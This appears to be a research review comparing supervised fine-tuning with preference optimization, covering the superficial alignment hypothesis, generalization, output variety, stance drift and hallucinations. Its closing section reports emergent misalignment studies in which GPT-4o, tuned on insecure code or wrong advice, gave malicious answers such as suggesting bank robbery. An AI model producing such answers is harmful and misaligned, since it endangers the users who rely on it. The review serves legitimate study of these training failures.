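To see what was improving, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes in the wrong answers. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 training examples and then changed little. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, which was 7,500 examples for school mathematics.

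A judge can strongly prefer the less accurate model, as a comparison with LIMA's data shows. The researchers tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first answered 14.7% of the test problems correctly and the second 46.5%. GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's only 0.24% of the time. Only the mathematics-trained model was right on at least 31.8% of the problems, and GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer on all but 15.6%, so it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16%. On the questions with several steps, however, it usually preferred the more accurate model.

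These experiments contradict the claim that a small set of examples is enough, at least for reasoning. They don't show where the ability came from. Llama-3 must have seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and the extra examples may have made it better at using what it knew, which would fit the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues instead treat the improved reasoning as a new capability.

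They also tested whether tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. After tuning on a question about each event, the model answered 65 of those same questions correctly, up from 8, which shows little more than memorisation. A harder test used new questions that combined each event with another fact, such as the father of the singer with the year's most-streamed song. The model got 37 of these right. A copy that had first learned to answer in several steps got 55, compared with 27 before it was tuned on the news. Tuning can evidently add usable knowledge, though it can also encourage a model to invent facts. These results rule out the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining, but the original wording was "almost entirely", and 100 events is a small sample.

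### Separating shallow changes from deep ones

The dispute depends on what counts as superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) proposed a measurable definition in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model processes its input through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues call a change superficial if retraining only this output layer can reproduce it. The earlier layers, where the model relates the words of its input to one another, stay as pretraining left them.

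They took base models from the Llama 2 family and trained only the output layer to match the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat. They then compared the results with URIAL and with SFT on LIMA's data. These are the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | School mathematics, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests (lower is safer) |
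|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| SFT on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| New output layer only | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the safety gain. Averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Much, but not all, of the difference between the base model and the assistant is therefore shallow in this sense.

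One problem asks for the total cost of some pastries, which is $694. The base model added up the prices per dozen, ignored the quantities and gave $203. With the new output layer, it worked in steps and got the three subtotals right ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. Llama-2-chat gave the correct total, but the base model would have ranked 8 above 6 as its first digit. In the token count used by Lin and colleagues, this would be one changed token among many, even though it determined whether the answer was correct.

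The low scores for LIMA's data and URIAL in mathematics and truthfulness show that even a shallow effect can take more than a few examples to produce. The output layer was trained on Llama-2-chat's probabilities, which carry far more information than 1,000 written answers. Training on LIMA's data even made the base model less safe, perhaps because it made the model more likely to answer and included only 13 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests.

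### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nothing makes the output layer the natural boundary between shallow and deep. They measure instead how much information someone would have to add to a pretrained model to reach a given score on a task:

complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

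Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks would need a very long program from scratch, but only a short one if the program can call on a pretrained model. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. Its length doesn't include standard software or the model itself.

No procedure can find the shortest program with certainty, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. They used three open base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. The shortest useful programs were prompts, medium-length ones contained training examples, and the longest contained extra weights.

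This explains how earlier studies could reach such different conclusions. A few hundred bytes may get a model most of the way to its best score, while the last few points need far more. Raghavendra and colleagues emphasised how long the scores kept rising, while Zhou and colleagues emphasised how quickly a model became good. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition and decline to set a length or score that would count as superficial. This makes the claim measurable but also means no single result can confirm or refute it.

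A developer may need many demonstrations to find a short program, because the researchers count only the length of the finished program, not the data or computation used to find it. A small file of extra weights may be the result of training on many thousands of examples. The measure also doesn't favour demonstrations over preferences. Each label in a simple preference dataset carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons used for the Reddit summarizer contain at most 8 kilobytes of human judgement, excluding the posts and summaries.

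The researchers also applied this measure to full post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, because the model already contained most of what the program previously had to supply. Post-training also raised the best mathematics score of the smallest model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than the base version reached with any program the researchers found. This suggests that post-training did more than make existing performance easier to reach, but it doesn't prove a new ability, because better programs may exist and the post-training data included the training sets for these tests.

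### A few demonstrations against preference optimization

None of these studies compares two copies of the same base model, one tuned on a small demonstration set and the other trained by preference optimization, with all else equal. The closest comparisons are between Llama-2-chat and its base model given a small set of demonstrations, and their results conflict. On Lin and colleagues' general questions, the 70-billion-parameter base model with three examples in its prompt scored slightly higher than Llama-2-chat of the same size. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored far below Llama-2-chat in mathematics, truthfulness and safety after SFT on LIMA's data.

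Model size may explain part of this, since URIAL also lost slightly to Llama-2-chat at 7 billion parameters. The choice of test probably matters more, because a few examples can teach the style that judges reward in general answers, but that style earns no credit on a mathematics test.

Even the large gaps don't measure the effect of preference optimization alone. Llama-2-chat also learned from many more demonstrations than LIMA's 1,000, so it would probably have beaten a model tuned on LIMA's examples even without preference training. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tune a base model on LIMA's examples, train one copy further on preference pairs and another on more demonstrations, and test both for accuracy and win rate.

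## How do the two methods affect transfer, variety and expressed opinions?

Preference-trained models usually do better than SFT models on kinds of input neither was trained on, but their answers to any one prompt vary less. The opinions a model expresses seem to come mostly from its SFT data, though preference optimization can shift them more than the main study of the subject suggests.

### From familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones

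In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA: an SFT model, the same model with best-of-16 selection, and the same model after PPO. For summarization, they used the Reddit posts and preference labels from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of new Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail news articles with human-written ones.

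Best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit text and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, a drop researchers call the generalization gap. Preference training with PPO therefore produced a better news summarizer than SFT but did little to narrow the gap.

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgements, which the researchers compared with people's on 25 inputs per test set. On news, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summary to the human-written one 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while people gave each model 30%. On Reddit, GPT-4 gave each model 40%, while people gave PPO 48% and SFT 40%. These samples are too small to show which model people would prefer, but Stiennon and colleagues' human raters also favoured preference training on news.

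For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from AlpacaFarm. Their SFT model was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which also supplied the reference answers for the tests. One test set resembled the training instructions, and another, AlpacaEval, drew on a wider range of sources. The hardest contained instructions with several connected steps, such as sorting a list of emotions into two categories and explaining why each belongs there.

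PPO did best on all three sets. The generalization gap was about the same for every method on AlpacaEval, but much smaller for PPO on the instructions with several steps. Answer length may have contributed, since GPT-4 may rate PPO's longer answers more highly when an instruction has many parts.

The paper's abstract reports that RLHF generalizes better than SFT, particularly when the new inputs are very different. The discussion section qualifies this, calling the results "mixed" after accounting for performance on familiar inputs. PPO had a higher win rate than SFT on every unfamiliar test set, but its drop in performance from familiar inputs was clearly smaller only on the hardest set.

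### More methods, and demonstrations from the new domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the test of transfer from Reddit to news with newer base models and more training methods. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's win rates against the human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano. The "teacher" is a larger language model that wrote new summaries of the news articles.

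| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, both on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO, both on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, both on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, then DPO on Reddit | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 |
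| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |
| The same, then DPO with the teacher's summaries as the chosen ones | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

Preference training on Reddit helped with news. DPO, PPO and GRPO each raised the news win rate by 22 to 24 points over SFT on the same domain.

Karouzos and colleagues call DPO and similar methods "highly brittle" because of their large gaps. That seems too harsh, because a small gap is no advantage if it comes from poor performance on familiar inputs. DPO's news win rate was within two points of PPO's and GRPO's, and its gap was large because it did so well on Reddit. PPO had a negative gap partly because it made the model worse on Reddit, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

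The study revises part of the earlier picture by showing that demonstrations from the new domain can improve results there more than preferences from the old domain. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries reached 57.3% on news, nearly as high as preference training on Reddit alone. SFT on the teacher's news summaries did far better than either, and adding DPO lowered the result.

The teacher's writing quality explains only part of this. When the researchers tuned the model on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts instead, SFT had a win rate of 44.2% on news. A tenth of the teacher's news summaries worked as well as the full set, with a news win rate of 83.7%. But these win rates are against the CNN/DailyMail highlights, which lost to the articles' opening sentences in earlier work.

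Preference training made less difference when the domains were closer. The researchers trained models on answers from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on questions from another, AskCulinary. The SFT model beat the human answers in 60.1% of comparisons, and the model trained with SFT and then DPO beat them in 61.5%. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey were there for flavour. The DPO model answered like an engineer, explaining how the vegetables soak up fat that could smoke or start a fire. When a judge was told to penalize answers in the wrong style for the forum, the win rates fell to 57.1% for SFT and 57.6% for SFT followed by DPO.

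Safety training transferred unevenly. Models trained on examples about cybercrime were tested on requests about violence and physical harm, and OpenAI's moderation tool checked their answers. After SFT on the cybercrime examples, only 39 to 42% of answers were safe. When applied directly to the base model OLMo-3-7B, KTO reached 76.5% and DPO reached 58.1%. DPO could also undo gains from supervised training. SFT on the teacher's safe answers brought OLMo-3-7B to 95.6% on violence, but DPO on the teacher's pairs then reduced this to 63.1%. KTO did not cause a similar drop.

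### Learning a rule when answers can be checked

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found a larger contrast in a much-cited experiment, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with PPO, but the reward came from a program that checks whether an answer is correct rather than from human preferences, so the result bears only indirectly on preference optimization.

In one task, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, for example, the solution under the training rule is 10 + 6 + 5 + 3. Under the test rule it could be (13 − 5) × (6 − 3). The prompt stated the rule each time, so a model that had learned to apply it could adjust.

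The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The researchers also varied the images without changing the rules, by switching from black suits to red or from routes in New York to those in other cities.

All the models started with some SFT, then had either reinforcement learning or more SFT, with the same amount of computation. The table shows percentage scores on the changed tasks.

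| Change in the test | At the start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Relative directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Relative directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red suits, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score fell with more SFT and rose with reinforcement learning, but the paper's title fits some rows better than others. With new card values, reinforcement learning added only three or four points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. For relative directions, most of the difference between the two methods comes from the sharp drop in score after SFT.

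The model could revise its answer after the program checked it, and reinforcement learning helped more when there were more checks. It improved the score on new card values by 6.0 points with ten checking steps, compared with 0.5 points with one. Reinforcement learning also depended on SFT. It failed completely from the base model, which wrote rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and it couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT on one rule.

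The collapse that Chu and colleagues observed is better evidence against narrow demonstrations than against SFT in general. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT generalizes well, even to much harder tasks, when the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include written-out reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap with RL by filtering the SFT data.

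### Less variety for the same prompt

Some loss of variety is expected after preference optimization, but the amount depends on how strongly the training favors preferred answers. In the three-answer example from the start, two answers drawn from the SFT model differ 46% of the time. After preference optimization with β = 0.25, they differ only 11% of the time. With β = 1, they differ 50% of the time, because the excellent and adequate answers have more equal shares.

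Kirk and colleagues measured variety both within and across prompts. Within prompts, they compared 16 summaries of the same post, drawn at temperature 1, for each of 500 posts. Across prompts, they took one summary of each post and compared those. One measure counts distinct word sequences, corrected for length, and another uses a separate model to estimate how far the summaries differ in meaning. The figures below are for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of base models from Meta. Higher numbers mean more variety.

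| Measure | Within a prompt, SFT | Within a prompt, PPO | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The PPO model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. In the LLaMA experiments, PPO also slightly reduced variety across prompts. Kirk and colleagues interpret this reduction as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to produce similar text whatever the prompt. The smaller OPT models had the same tendency but the largest did not, so the evidence for collapse across prompts is much weaker than the evidence for reduced variety within a prompt.

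The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in instruction following, though they suspect their measures don't work well on long answers. The evidence for a trade-off between performance and variety therefore comes only from summarization, where variety matters less than in fiction because a reader normally needs only one summary. The measures also count a bad alternative as much as a good one.

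In the LLaMA experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced both variety and win rates. Under the formula for the ideal tuned model, it should have restored variety, because a large enough β returns the SFT model. At least some of the loss of variety therefore probably comes from the way PPO trains. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports this view. Its modified form of RLHF raised the variety of Reddit summaries by 18% and 14% over PPO for two small Llama models, while keeping a good balance between variety and quality.

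Karouzos and colleagues also found less variety after preference training. On the measure of variety in meaning, SFT on Reddit scored 0.46 and DPO scored 0.24. The choice of demonstrations also had a large effect, as SFT on the mixture of Reddit and news scored only 0.31 without preference training. When the data came from the teacher, methods that train on a fixed dataset scored 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's own new answers, scored 0.22 and 0.25.

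The teacher's repetitive phrasing explains part of that fall. A DPO model trained on the teacher's summaries began its own summaries of articles on food, a Greek island and football with the same words, "The article discusses". About 10% of its summaries followed the teacher's template, close to the teacher's own 10.5%, compared with 0.2% for models trained on Reddit. These summaries still had high win rates because the judge model evaluated them one at a time, and each read well enough on its own.

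### Opinions set early by demonstrations

Training for helpful answers can also change the positions a model takes on political and moral questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four base models through both stages of training to find out when this happens. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They rewrote statements as questions and left out purely factual ones.

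At regular checkpoints, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. This measures the stance of a model's answers, which is narrower than what people usually mean by its values.

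SFT changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Developers use both datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers generated by a language model, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

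The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the SFT models. SimPO is similar to DPO but has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and requires the chosen one to lead by a fixed margin. The preference data came from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization caused "minimal to no value drift", but their own results for UltraFeedback include some sizeable changes in stance:

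| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
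| Climate change | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate change | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is hard to call minimal. Its increase of 0.18 on immigration was larger than the 0.15 that the paper treats as a clear effect of SFT on Alpaca. All three methods also made neutral answers less common on every topic, so these changes don't look like random variation. Preference optimization seems to have changed stances, though usually by less than SFT on WildChat did.

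### Preference pairs with opposite opinions

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the content of the preference pairs. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take almost the same stance and differ more in length, tone or style, so training on them provides little signal for changing the model's position. This fits the earlier finding that models learn from the differences between paired answers in preference training.

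To test the explanation, they built a dataset in which the pairs did disagree. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answers were the chosen ones, and in the other the labels were reversed. Here are the changes in support for immigration, with the smaller Llama model used for the pairs with opposite stances:

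| Method | UltraFeedback | Pairs with opposite stances, support chosen |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The DPO result strongly supports the explanation, but PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with opposing pairs than with ordinary ones. The starting models may have differed between the two experiments, so small differences in the table mean little, but a lack of disagreement in the data can't be the main thing that limited those two methods. The researchers attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and found that weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. They think SimPO stops early because its training signal fades once the chosen answer leads by the required margin, but changing the margin made little difference.

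DPO was also less effective when it went against the SFT model's existing stance. Training with chosen answers that opposed immigration moved the model towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. A low starting probability could explain much of this. If training multiplied the odds of a stance by ten, for example, a stance that began at 40% would rise to 87%, but one that began at 5% would reach only 34%.

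## How do models tuned on demonstrations fail?

Models tuned on demonstrations can copy their demonstrators' mistakes, lose facts they had learned, and make up facts when they lack the real ones. Bad demonstrations in one narrow field can also make a model behave badly in fields the demonstrations didn't cover. Preference optimization has clearly fixed the copying of mistakes, but there is less evidence on the other failures.

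Stiennon and colleagues list three weaknesses of imitation: it treats grave and trivial errors equally, it copies poor demonstrations, and the model drifts as it continues its own text. Their main comparison can't separate these weaknesses because PPO replaces the loss, adds judgements of quality and trains on the model's own text all at once. Its advantage over SFT could come from any of the three changes.

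### Grave errors and drift

The SFT loss doesn't separate serious errors from harmless changes in wording. If a model splits its probability evenly between the demonstrator's word and one alternative, the loss on that word is 0.69 whether the alternative is a harmless synonym or changes a dose from 5 milligrams to 50. Preference labels can reflect the difference if the labeller notices the error. The reward model for Reddit summaries almost always scored a summary above a version with the people's roles swapped, so it had learned to penalise at least one kind of serious error. But this doesn't show that the SFT model made errors because its loss treated them like harmless changes. Testing that would require an experiment that weights serious errors more heavily in the SFT loss and changes nothing else.

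Preference optimization has had mixed success in reducing factual errors in SFT models. Labellers in the Reddit study rated summaries more accurate after PPO than before. In the earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues, which used noisier labels and smaller models, PPO after SFT made little difference to accuracy.

Drift becomes more likely as answers get longer. If each token has a 1% chance of being something no demonstrator would write, an answer of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one such token. The harm depends on how well the model recovers, which SFT never teaches it to do. One remedy is to train the model on text it generates itself. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, in which a teacher model gives feedback on the student model's own sequences.

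PPO also trains on the model's own answers, which should reduce drift. It is unclear how much of PPO's advantage comes from this. In Yang and colleagues' factual-question experiment, SFT on the model's own correct answers did slightly better than SFT on a fixed dataset, but the two sets of answers also differed in other ways, and short factual answers leave little room for drift.

### Copied mistakes

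The effect of poor demonstrations is easier to isolate, because researchers can vary the quality of the demonstrations while keeping the number the same. Zhou and colleagues did this with Stack Exchange answers, and training on filtered answers gave better results than training on unfiltered ones. Preference optimization can repair this failure. In the Reddit study, the SFT model roughly matched the posters it imitated, and further training with PPO made it perform much better than they did.

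Before today's assistants, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) described how language models repeat common human errors. It defines imitative falsehoods as false statements that a model assigns high probability to because they are common in its training text. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model said you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

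The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the errors in their training text more thoroughly. Part of this is due to how the questions were selected. The researchers chose 437 of them by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding any that it consistently answered correctly. But other model families showed the same trend.

Most of those models were base models, and later tuning changed the results considerably. InstructGPT's large gain on these questions came with PPO, not SFT. Pan and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they applied both further SFT and DPO to the same SFT model. With UltraFeedback data, SFT on only the chosen responses achieved about two thirds of DPO's gain on TruthfulQA, so most of the improvement required only better demonstrations.

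### Correct facts that the model doesn't know

Even a correct demonstration can do harm. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, was among several researchers who conjectured that SFT teaches a model to make things up when its demonstrations contain facts it doesn't know. The argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining gives a model some facts and not others, and demonstrators write from their own knowledge without knowing which facts the model has.
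2. Suppose a demonstration asks where Benedict is and answers "Hubbard County". If the model already associates the two, SFT can lower the loss by making it use that association.
3. If the model has no such association, it can memorise this one answer. It can also learn a habit that lowers the loss on every example of this kind, which is to name a plausible place whenever the question is about an unfamiliar one.
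4. The habit carries over to unfamiliar places that were not in the training data, where the plausible answer is usually false.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used short factual questions generated from Wikidata, a public database. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten prompts. For each prompt, they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct.

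They then tuned the model on sets of equal size that differed in how well the model already knew the facts. They measured accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point (5 to 10 passes through the data) and again after 50 passes, when the model had learned every training example.

| How the base model answered the training questions | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, best stopping point | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
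|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly at temperature 0 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes correctly at temperature 0 | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Correctly only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never correctly | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on unknown facts to the end made the model fail on almost half the questions it had always answered correctly before. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm came late. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown facts from a mixed set made almost no difference, but after 50 passes, the model trained with them did worse than the one trained without them.

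The most useful demonstrations, though not the safest, contained facts that the model sometimes got right. They apparently helped by teaching the model to use knowledge it could not yet retrieve reliably.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, the accuracy of the model trained on the original answers fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with long training. At its best stopping point, the model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 57% for the original model, but it also gave fewer correct answers, 36% compared with 43%. With long training, its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%. The researchers didn't test DPO, so their study doesn't show whether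 preference optimization would repair or worsen the damage.

### A habit of guessing, or forgotten facts?

A habit of guessing about unfamiliar places shouldn't make a model wrong about familiar ones, so the damage to well-known facts still needs explaining. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the damage on newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

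The researchers then invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds of fact were new to the model, so a general habit of asserting unknown things should have lowered accuracy equally in both cases. After the model learned a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points. Partly realistic names caused intermediate drops.

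Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with old facts about similar names. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model wrong about Milan. This is good evidence about why models forget, but it doesn't refute the original conjecture, which is mainly about questions the model had never been able to answer. The test included only questions the model had known.

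Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how unfamiliar training questions affect a model's guesses. They tuned one Llama-2-7B model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on a set in which the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as answers. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities spread over all four letters, while the second's moved towards an even split between B and C. Each model had learned how to guess from the answers to its unfamiliar training questions, and it guessed that way when it didn't know the answer.

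The same pattern appeared with trivia questions. As new questions became less familiar, a model trained on correct answers to everything gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the model declined to answer familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. The number of these labels therefore mattered less than whether they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge.

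### Can the damage be undone?

Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting within SFT. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then penalised the KL divergence from that copy while the model learned the new facts. Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well. On ordinary instruction data from Alpaca, the penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. PPO uses a similar penalty, but that penalty normally keeps the model close to the SFT model, which may already have lost the facts.

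Kang and colleagues showed that PPO can reduce made-up facts in the same SFT model. Reinforcement learning can reward caution without anyone writing cautious demonstrations. In one of their trivia experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3, and "I don't know" scored 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), so it should answer only when p is above 0.6. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, answering never scored lower than "I don't know", and the model guessed.

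They applied the same idea to longer answers, training Llama-2-7B with SFT and then PPO to write biographies and summarize the plots of books and films. An automated fact-checker supplied the labels for the reward models, adding 2 points for each true statement and subtracting 3 for each false one. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers and the other on Llama 2's own.

| Share of statements that were true | SFT | SFT, then PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | SFT, then PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers |
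|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The reward models also had a knowledge mismatch. One, built on Llama 2, was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, which contained true statements it couldn't verify, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar statements in general. The other was trained on Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly wrong when the questions were unfamiliar, so it learned to give unfamiliar statements low scores.

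When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog and his owner. After PPO with the better reward model, it described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets. This training greatly reduced the number of false statements without reducing the number of true ones. However, the reward came from fact-checking, not from people's preferences, and a labeller who can't check the facts might well prefer the detailed but false answer.

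### Bad examples that spread

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports an imitation failure that, unlike those above, does not stay fairly close to the training data. As *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, GPT-4o had SFT on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code. It then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The model learned to write insecure code from the demonstrations, but the fault also generalized into a wider pattern that no demonstration contained.

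The apparent intent of the examples seems to matter more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original study's main control, in which the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not with correct advice on the same subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. In a controlled test of poor demonstrations, the researchers also mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples before it had even a mild effect.

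They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because this makes the advice more likely and so lowers the SFT loss. The character's other behaviour would also become more likely. To test this, they looked for directions in the model's internal activity that became stronger after the bad training. The most important direction was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed them.

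Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of such directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later draw bad answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different but compatible explanation, that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

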